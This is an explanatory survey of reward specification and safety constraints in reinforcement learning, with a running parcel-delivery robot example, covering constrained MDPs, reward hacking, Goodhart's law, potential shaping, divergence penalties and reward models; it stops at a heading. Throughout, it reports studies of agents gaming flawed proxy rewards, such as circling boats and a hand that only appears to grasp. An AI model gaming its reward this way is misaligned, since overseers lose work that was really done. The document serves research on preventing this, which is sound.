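# Reward specification and safety constraints in reinforcement learning: why they are different problems, alone, among other agents and from fixed data

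## Rewards, limits and the three settings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot under a program's control) learns how to act by trial and error. When the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number, called the reward, but nobody shows it the correct action. The reward often comes late. In a board game, for example, a good move may earn nothing until the game ends forty moves later. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this delay to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to games, robots, data-centre cooling and medical treatment, and more recently to fine-tuning large language models.

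A reward gives the agent something to seek, but most real tasks also have outcomes the agent must avoid. A robot arm must not strain its joints, for example, and a car must not hit anyone. An engineer can try to express such a limit through the reward or state it separately as a constraint. Rewards and constraints fail in different ways, and fixing one can leave the other broken.

### The Markov decision process

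The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it as a list of five things, $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to it.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition function, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
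- $r(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" refers to the assumption about $P$ that the next state depends on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes now, 9 if it comes after one step, and about 3.5 if it comes after ten.

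A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be random, so $\pi(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability of choosing $a$ in state $s$. If the agent follows a policy from some starting state, it collects a sequence of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return. Chance enters through the transitions and perhaps through the policy too, so the return differs from one run to the next. The agent's task is therefore to maximize its expected value:

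$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^{2}\, r(s_2, a_2) + \cdots \big]$$

$s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the runs that the policy could produce. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the same expectation for a run that begins in state $s$, and $J(\pi)$ is the average of $V^{\pi}$ over the possible starting states. With full knowledge of $P$ and $r$, the best policy could be computed. A reinforcement learning agent lacks that knowledge, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, so it has to learn its policy from experience.

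$J(\pi)$ is a single number, so two policies with the same expected return count as equally good, even if one of them achieves it by running people over. A difference between two outcomes affects training only if it changes the reward.

### Adding a limit

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps all five parts and adds a cost function $c(s, a)$ and a budget $d$. The cost counts something unwanted, such as collisions, and adds up over time exactly as reward does. The problem becomes

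$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, c(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, c(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^{2}\, c(s_2, a_2) + \cdots \big] \le d$$

A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own budget. A policy that keeps every cost within its budget is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and assume that at least one feasible policy exists, which may not hold if the budgets are very strict.

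This formula keeps reward and cost separate. A policy that exceeds the cost limit is ruled out, however much reward it would earn. Policies within the limit are compared only by reward. If the limit is 0.1 collisions, a policy with 0.05 is no better than one with 0.1 unless it also earns more reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes safety in applications such as drone networks as "a design requirement rather than an optional penalty".

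Designers can state a limit as an average over many runs or in other ways. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations, some of which allow no violation at any step. Designers can also enforce a limit in several ways, including multipliers, which are penalty weights adjusted during training, and shields, which block or replace unsafe actions from outside the policy.

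### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot delivers parcels inside a building. For each delivery, it can drive through a corridor where people walk or take a detour. The corridor is quicker and gives a reward of 10, but the robot bumps into a person there with probability 0.2. The detour gives a reward of 6 and causes no bumps. The building's manager sets a limit of 0.1 expected bumps per delivery.

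This is about the smallest CMDP that is still interesting. It has one state and two actions, and every delivery ends after one choice, so the discount plays no part. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot picks the corridor. Then

$$\text{expected reward} = 10p + 6(1 - p) = 6 + 4p, \qquad \text{expected cost} = 0.2p$$

The budget requires $0.2p \le 0.1$, which means $p \le 0.5$. Expected reward rises with $p$, so the robot should take the corridor half the time.

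| Share of deliveries through the corridor | Expected reward | Expected bumps | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| A quarter | 7 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Half | 8 | 0.10 | Yes, exactly |
| Three quarters | 9 | 0.15 | No |
| All | 10 | 0.20 | No |

The best feasible policy tosses a coin to choose between the corridor and the detour. An ordinary finite MDP never requires such randomness, because at least one deterministic policy is always optimal. Here the two deterministic policies are "always corridor", which breaks the budget, and "always detour", which earns 6. Tossing the coin earns 2 more units of reward per delivery than always taking the detour.

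Kushwaha and colleagues mention possible randomness in connection with several constraints, but the robot example shows that a single constraint can require it. The number of constraints limits how much randomness a CMDP can require. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves, for finite problems that satisfy a technical condition on how the states connect, that an optimal policy with $K$ constraints never needs to randomize in more than $K$ states. That theorem concerns long-run averages, while *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that for discounted returns with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ actions more than a policy without randomness would. The robot has one constraint and uses one extra action, the most this second bound allows.

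A robot that strictly alternated between the routes would reach the same averages without a coin toss, but it would have to remember its last delivery, which a policy that depends only on the present state cannot do. With either version, people in the corridor face the full 0.2 when the robot comes through. The budget limits only the average over deliveries, which may not be what the manager should have asked for.

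### Two questions about one robot

A robot's reward can express what the designer wants even when its limits are stated incorrectly or the robot breaks them. A robot can also keep correctly stated limits while its reward fails to express what the designer wants.

Suppose a robot's rewards of 10 and 6 exactly measure what a quick and a slow delivery are worth to the people waiting for parcels. If the robot is trained with no budget for bumps, it will still take the corridor every time and bump someone on about one trip in five. This happens because training set no limit on bumps, not because the reward measures deliveries incorrectly.

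A robot can stay within its budget of 0.1 bumps per delivery and still be useless if its reward comes from a sensor that registers a parcel as delivered when it lands outside any door. It may even learn to drop parcels at the nearest door on purpose. This is reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured reward without doing what the designer wanted. Tightening the bump budget would not make the robot deliver parcels to the right address.

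A limit can fail in two ways. If the bump sensor misses light contacts, the robot can respect the stated limit and still hit too many people. Even when the sensor is accurate and the limit is right, a poorly trained robot can break it.

Kushwaha and colleagues call reward specification "complementary" to safe reinforcement learning, the field that works on constraints, and suggest combining the two. There is some reason to treat them as a single problem, because the manager dislikes bumps and a reward that truly expressed the manager's wishes would already include a penalty for them. But someone would still have to choose the size of that penalty, and it is not obvious that any size would reproduce the behaviour of the coin-tossing robot.

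### How early safety research sorted the problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known early list of such failures, instead grouped them by where in the design process things went wrong. It described five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed systems, and used an office cleaning robot as its running example. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, presented the paper as a remedy for a debate that had been mostly hypothetical.

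In one group of problems, the designer has written down the wrong objective. A cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that makes cleaning faster (a negative side effect), or switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). In another group, the designer could judge the robot's behaviour correctly, but it is impractical to do so often, for instance by asking every time whether a stray object belongs to someone. In the last group, the objective is correct and the problems come from the learning. The robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or carries habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

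Amodei and colleagues have no separate group for constraints, which appear in more than one of their groups. On side effects, they write that the designer should have formalized something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", and they consider giving the agent a limited budget of impact. A missing constraint therefore counts as a wrong objective. But the wet mop example also involves keeping within a limit, and it belongs to the group where the objective is right.

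*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) turns eight AI safety problems into nine small test environments, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent sees a reward function $R$ but not the performance function $R^*$, which measures how well it does what the designers wanted. The paper classes a problem as one of specification if $R$ and $R^*$ differ, and as one of robustness if they are identical and something other than an incorrect reward makes the reward hard to earn.

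| Specification ($R \ne R^*$) | Robustness ($R = R^*$) |
|---|---|
| Accepting interruption | Self-modification |
| Avoiding side effects | Changed conditions after training |
| Behaving the same without a supervisor | Friendly or hostile surroundings |
| Reward gaming | Safe exploration |

In one of the specification problems, a box stands between the agent and its goal, and pushing it straight down leaves it permanently stuck in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, reports that the direct route earns 45 on $R$ but only 35 on $R^*$, while the careful route earns 43 on both. An agent that sees only $R$ therefore pushes the box into the corner to gain two points. The hidden score, $R^*$, combines task and safety in one number, as the sceptic would wish, but someone had to choose the ten-point penalty for leaving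 the box in a corner.

Safe exploration is on the other side of the table, although it is the only problem in the suite with an explicit constraint. A robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island to reach a goal. It receives its distance from the nearest water as side information, and the designers want that distance to stay above zero both during and after learning. Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, two standard algorithms at the time. Both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither had a way to use the side information, so the constraint had no effect on them.

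Leike and colleagues argue that specification problems deserve priority because robustness problems tend to correct themselves. An agent earns more reward by becoming more robust, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to fix the fault. The argument is sound for rewards, but the island result shows that it helps little with limits. Water ends the episode, so the agents had an incentive to avoid it. They learned to do so, but only after breaking a hundred robots, when the instruction was to break none. Comparing $R$ with $R^*$ shows whether the reward is right, but not whether the agent stays within a limit while it learns.

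Both groupings are still in use. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) restates the 2016 grouping and notes that later authors widened "safety" to include monitoring and effects on society. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models in the gridworlds and keeps the division into specification and robustness.

### Learning alone, from records, and among others

In the robot example, we assumed the bump probability of 0.2 was known. A real learner has to estimate it, and what it can observe and try depends on the setting.

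In online learning with a single agent, the learner acts in its environment and observes the resulting state, reward and cost. It can try any action, which is the setting's great strength because the robot can settle any doubt about the corridor by driving through it. This freedom is also dangerous, because the robot bumps into people while it collects the data for its estimate of 0.2.

In offline learning, also known as batch learning, the learner cannot try actions for itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) describes it as learning from "pre-recorded experiences", meaning a fixed set of states, actions, rewards and perhaps costs that some other policy produced. Wachi and colleagues point out that this training is safe in itself because the learner does not act while it learns. The risk comes when the finished policy starts to act. If the records contain only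 detours, they include no bumps but also no information about the corridor. Many offline methods are therefore pessimistic, in that they treat actions with little data as bad until there is evidence otherwise.

In multi-agent learning, several agents act in the same environment. The usual model is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s as the stochastic game. The next state depends on the actions of all agents, and each agent has its own reward, though a team may share one. An agent can try only its own actions and often sees only part of the state. If the others are also learning, the same action can have different results later. Leike and colleagues left most multi-agent problems out of their suite because they were harder to express as gridworlds. If a second delivery robot is added to the corridor, the 0.2 is no longer constant, because the chance of a bump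 now depends on what the other robot does. The manager also has to decide whether the budget of 0.1 applies to each robot or to the pair.

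## How agents exploit a flawed reward function

A designer can rarely measure everything that makes an outcome good, so they usually use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward. Training searches through policies and keeps the changes that raise the expected return under the proxy. The proxy may agree with the true reward on all the behaviour the designer had in mind but differ from it elsewhere. If the proxy overrates some odd behaviour, a thorough search tends to produce a policy that behaves that way.

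In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent drove in circles and hit the same targets again and again. The problem was the score, not the learning. (An agent can also pick up the wrong goal from a correct reward, a separate failure known as goal misgeneralization.)

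### Three sources of error

The delivery robot example shows where such errors come from. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 12 points, minus one point for each minute on the way. The corridor takes two minutes and the detour six, so the rewards are 10 and 6, as before. The robot can also drop the parcel at the nearest door, which takes no time and is worth nothing. This example leaves out the limit on bumps.

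| Reward function | Corridor | Detour | Nearest door | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 6 | 0 | Corridor |
| Missing term: no charge for time | 12 | 12 | 0 | Corridor or detour |
| Wrong weight: half the charge for time | 11 | 9 | 0 | Corridor |
| Faulty sensor: any door counts as delivery | 10 | 6 | 12 | Nearest door |

When the term is missing, the robot has no reason to hurry. The wrong weight does no harm in this case, but a larger error would. With a penalty of seven points a minute, the two real deliveries would score −2 and −30, and the robot would score highest by dumping the parcel. The faulty sensor has the same effect, even though the designer chose every term and weight correctly.

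A proxy can also do damage without the agent exploiting it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes proxies that give a bad output a reward above the agent's current average but below that of the best output. Training can then stall near the bad output.

### Stronger agents and sudden changes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of flawed proxy rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, then scored the resulting policies on the true reward.

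| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
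| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws into three kinds. Misweighting gives part of the reward the wrong weight. An ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as rewarding speed when the goal is short commutes. They also classed the missing political cost as an ontological error. A scope error measures something over too small an area or too short a time.

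The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp, where the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks let the self-driving cars merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp, leaving their passengers stuck. This raised the average because the many cars already on the highway kept their speed. Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for a change like this, where a network past a certain size adopts a different kind of behaviour and the true reward drops sharply. Tests on smaller networks would have given little warning of it.

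Forms of capability other than model size also mattered. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID task, more testing gave the agent better information but led to slightly worse results. In Riverraid, the proxy underweighted smooth movement. Longer training on it first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, although larger networks had not lowered the true reward.

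Agents can exploit a proxy reward even when it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two in most of their tests, including tests where the agent exploited the proxy. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing the policies' actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector did about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

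These results are dated. The networks were small, and the researchers chose the flaws, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail in general. The researchers also chose the true reward. In the glucose task, they took the perspective of a patient who struggles to pay for insulin, so they treated cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. Later papers that use the glucose task reverse the two.

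### Hackability

Pan and colleagues had to train agents to find out which proxies would fail. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could rule out failure in advance. They call two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

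where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. A change that raises one return and leaves the other where it was does not count.

The first example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. If the true reward for each room is 1 and the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the pair of reward functions is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A designer can safely leave things out of the proxy if everything left out matters less than anything that remains.

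The robot in this example can only choose rooms deterministically. If an agent may also choose at random, an unhackable proxy has almost no freedom to rank policies differently from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is constant, rating all policies the same, or if both rank all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) A useful unhackable proxy must therefore rank every pair of policies as the true reward does.

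The result is so strict because expected return is linear. Every policy has visit counts, the discounted number of times it can expect to take each action in each state. Multiplying each count by the reward for that state and action, and adding up, gives the return:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

Each policy is thus a point in a space of visit counts, and a reward function makes return a linear function of position in that space. Policies with equal return therefore lie on straight, parallel contours. If the contours of two reward functions run in different directions, they cross, and near any crossing a small change in policy can raise the return under one reward function while lowering it under the other. To rule this out, the two reward functions must have the same contours, with return increasing in the same direction.

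The robot's proxy with half the time penalty ranks the three options correctly, giving the corridor 11, the detour 9 and the nearest door 0 against true returns of 10, 6 and 0, but it fails this test. A robot that takes the corridor on 70% of trips and the nearest door on the rest has a true return of 7 and a proxy return of 7.7. If it switches to the detour on every trip, its proxy return rises to 9 and its true return falls to 6. With the corridor at 11 and the nearest door at 0, the proxy would be unhackable only if it gave the detour exactly 6.6.

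The theorem still holds if the designer considers only policies that are close to optimal, or only those that are close to deterministic, because each of these sets still leaves room for small steps in every direction. It does not apply to finite sets of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The robot with only two routes shows why this condition is needed. Suppose it has three policies, which are to take the corridor never, half the time or always. Any reward that is not constant must rank them in that order or in reverse.

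A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking, however. A robot fully trained on the proxy of 11, 9 and 0 will take the corridor every time, as it should. The definition also counts conflicts that are no cause for concern, such as a policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return that training will never find. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict, and offer it as a starting point.

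They still conclude that designers should limit the available policies, limit the optimization, or look for alternatives to maximizing a reward, such as constrained reinforcement learning. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) are less hopeful about constraints, because they think these only move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints and their weights.

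### Proxies that work under ordinary behaviour

Designers choose proxies that seem to track what they want. Average speed looks like a sensible measure of traffic flow because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They fix a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

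This standard is much less strict than unhackability. A mediocre agent is hacking only if the designer would have been better off with the base policy. The definition also excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

Suppose the robot's base policy takes the corridor on 50% of trips and the detour on 49%, and leaves the parcel at the nearest door on the remaining 1%. Under this policy, the proxy with the faulty sensor has a correlation of about 0.84 with the true reward. A policy optimized for the proxy leaves every parcel at the nearest door, which raises the proxy return from 8.06 to 12 and lowers the true return from 7.94 to 0. If the base policy had never used the nearest door, the correlation would have been 1, but optimizing the proxy would still have reduced the true return to 0, because the correlation reflects only the trips the base policy takes.

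Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five environments, including three of the tasks from Pan and colleagues. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without restraint produced a lower true reward than the base policy did.

### Goodhart's law as geometry

According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. In reinforcement learning, this often means that the true reward rises with the proxy for a while and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern using the same space of visit counts.

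In a finite MDP, the visit counts that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, where each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Each reward has a direction in which return rises fastest. The angle between the directions for the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two differ, and it is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. If the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, following the proxy raises the true reward at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

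With three options, the robot's solid is a triangle. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 5 for the smoother ride on the detour, which doesn't matter to people waiting for parcels. The proxy scores are now 10 for the corridor, 11 for the detour and 0 for the nearest door. A robot that starts by choosing at random has a true return of 5.3. If it follows the proxy's direction, it first stops choosing the nearest door and reaches a mix of 48% corridor and 52% detour, with a true return of 7.9. After that, the proxy can rise only if the robot shifts from the corridor to the detour, which lowers the true return to 6.

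Karwowski and colleagues looked for such declines in small grid worlds, trees and randomly generated MDPs, using proxies that blended the true reward with another random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Designers do not write rewards this way, so the figure shows that the effect is common in MDPs but not how often it occurs in practice.

They also derived a rule for stopping training early. The designer states the largest angle $\theta$ that could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when the gain in proxy return, per unit of distance moved through the space, falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the robot example, the angle is 28 degrees and the threshold is about 4.1. The gain is 8.6 on the first stretch and 0.7 on the second, so training stops at the turn. The robot keeps its true return of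 7.9 instead of dropping to 6, but it never reaches the 10 it could earn in the corridor.

This loss is typical of the experiments, in which early stopping prevented every decline but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops training once any true reward within the angle the designer chose could fall, even though many of those rewards would have kept rising. If that angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

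### Shaping a reward without changing its aim

Designers often add bonuses to guide an agent towards a distant goal, and the targets in a boat race look like bonuses of this kind. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add them without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

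$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

This holds for bounded potentials and a discount factor below 1. If a run can end, the final state must have a potential of zero. The potential terms then add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state, so the expected return of every policy shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

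Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 1 whenever it passes a halfway mark. It can earn 20 points by crossing the mark 20 times, twice what it earns by delivering a parcel through the corridor. Suppose instead that the halfway mark has a potential of 1 and everywhere else has 0. Ignoring the discount, the robot gains a point when it arrives at the mark and loses it when it leaves, so driving back and forth earns nothing.

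Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it cannot repair a flawed reward, because its guarantee is relative to the reward the designer started with. Shaping the true reward produces a proxy that ranks all policies correctly, one of the few kinds that the theorem of Skalse and colleagues permits. If the designer shapes the proxy that relies on the faulty sensor, the nearest door still ranks first.

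### Staying close to a policy that works

Since a correlated proxy is reliable where the base policy goes, Laidlaw and colleagues propose to penalize the agent for going elsewhere. Let $\Delta$ be a policy's gain in true return over the base policy and $\tilde\Delta$ its gain in proxy return, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. If the correlation is $r$, they prove that

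$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy's distribution of visits to states and actions differs from the base policy's. It grows very large when the new policy often visits states or actions that the base policy almost never visited. The bound covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy uses at least occasionally.

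For the robot with the faulty sensor, always taking the corridor gives a $\chi^2$ of 1. The bound guarantees a gain of at least 1.05 in true return, and the actual gain is 2.06. Always using the nearest door gives a $\chi^2$ of 99. The bound allows a loss of up to 8.9, and the actual loss is 7.9. A designer who trusted the bound would choose the corridor, even though the nearest door has the higher proxy reward.

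Laidlaw and colleagues based a training method on the bound. The figures below are median true returns over five training runs, with the divergence penalty applied to visit counts.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
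| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the traffic and glucose tasks, the penalty recovered more than four fifths of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it recovered only about a tenth. These results use the best penalty weight of those tried, and a designer who cannot observe the true reward would have to guess that weight.

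The penalty's effect depends on what it compares. Language-model training commonly penalizes a policy for choosing different actions from the base policy, but small differences can add up over a long task. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step was close to the base policy by this measure but still drove the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties on actions did not improve on the base policy in either the glucose or the pandemic task. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach by training policies against a set of sufficiently correlated rewards instead of a single proxy.

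### Repairing the proxy from feedback

A penalty for leaving the base policy limits the damage from a bad reward but leaves the reward as it is. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to correct it. People can also teach an agent a reward from scratch by comparing pairs of runs, but this takes many comparisons. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's proxy and learns only a correction $g$:

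$$\hat r(s, a, s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, then collects comparisons between runs of that policy and runs of a reference policy, which need not be very good. A neural network learns $g$ from these comparisons, and the next round begins with the corrected reward.

Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method uses two penalties to favour some over others. When the proxy already ranks a pair of runs correctly, the first penalty keeps $g$ near zero on both. When the proxy ranks them wrongly, the second keeps $g$ near zero on the run that people preferred, so the correction mostly changes the reward for the other run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reason that most known cases of reward hacking come from proxies that rate something too highly. Both penalties fade over the rounds in case this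 assumption is wrong.

The robot example shows why it matters to prefer lowering rewards over raising them. Suppose the sensor is faulty and the reference policy always takes the detour. In the first round, a person compares a parcel left at the nearest door (proxy reward 12) with one delivered by the detour (proxy reward 6) and prefers the detour. Raising the detour's reward to 13 would fit this answer, but the robot would then take the detour every time. Lowering the nearest door's reward to 5 also fits the answer, and it leaves the corridor with the highest reward, 10. The robot then behaves perfectly by taking the corridor, although nobody was asked about it.

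Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks and on the tomato-watering gridworld, with three training runs each. In all four, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and the divergence penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues. After two rounds it was clearly ahead on every task except traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch. It also worked with a reference policy that acted at random. Removing the two penalties on $g$ made performance lower and less stable.

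The researchers generated the comparisons in these tests from the true reward, with some random error, instead of asking people, because so many expert judgements would have cost too much. They prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. Unlike the experiments, the proof assumes error-free answers that judge each run by how far its actions fall short of the best ones. A repaired reward is also not necessarily safe to optimize without limit. Longer training on it gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance in the glucose task eventually deteriorated.

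## Rewards learned from people or computed by graders

The designers of the traffic and insulin simulators could write their proxy rewards as formulas. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers who train language models with reinforcement learning get the reward from a second model fitted to human judgements or from an automatic check, such as a suite of software tests. Both kinds of reward are still proxies. In this setting, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and, in the simplest treatment, the whole answer is a single action.

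### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a number $\hat r(x, y)$. Developers usually train it on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that links choices to an underlying reward $r$:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-[\,r(x,y) - r(x,y')\,]/\eta\big)}$$

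The number $\eta$ sets how noisy the choices are. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

Suppose people compare the delivery robot's two routes, with true rewards of 10 for the corridor and 6 for the detour. If $\eta = 1$, they prefer the corridor 98% of the time. If they pay less attention, so that $\eta = 4$, they prefer it 73% of the time. A developer who sees 73% and assumes $\eta = 1$ will conclude that the routes differ by 1 point instead of 4. The developer cannot tell from comparisons alone whether people judged a small difference carefully or a large one carelessly. Comparisons also cannot determine the overall level of reward, because adding a constant to every score leaves each difference unchanged.

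A reward model therefore predicts which answer people tend to pick, given what they can see. If they see only the drop-off and not the journey, they will choose between the corridor and the detour at random, and the fitted reward will not penalize time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model can also learn accidental patterns. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, it may learn to reward length itself.

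### The KL penalty

Like the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, the standard objective for language models subtracts a penalty for moving away from a base policy, here the model from which training started, $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

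The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy puts more probability on answers that the old one rarely gave. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's old probability by $\exp(\hat r / \beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

The robot with the faulty sensor shows what the penalty weight $\beta$ does. As before, its base policy takes the corridor on 50% of trips, takes the detour on 49%, and dumps the parcel at the nearest door on 1%. The proxy rewards for these three behaviours are 10, 6 and 12, and the true rewards are 10, 6 and 0.

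| Penalty weight $\beta$ | KL divergence | Parcels dumped | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 1% | 8.06 | 7.94 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 2% | 9.01 | 8.73 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 5% | 9.64 | 9.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 13% | 10.19 | 8.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.04 | 52% | 11.04 | 4.78 |
| 0.25 | 4.46 | 98% | 11.97 | 0.16 |

At first the robot mostly switches from the detour to the corridor, which is a real improvement. Once few detours remain, the proxy can rise only if the robot dumps more parcels. A designer who sees only the proxy column cannot tell where to stop.

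### How far a reward model can be trusted

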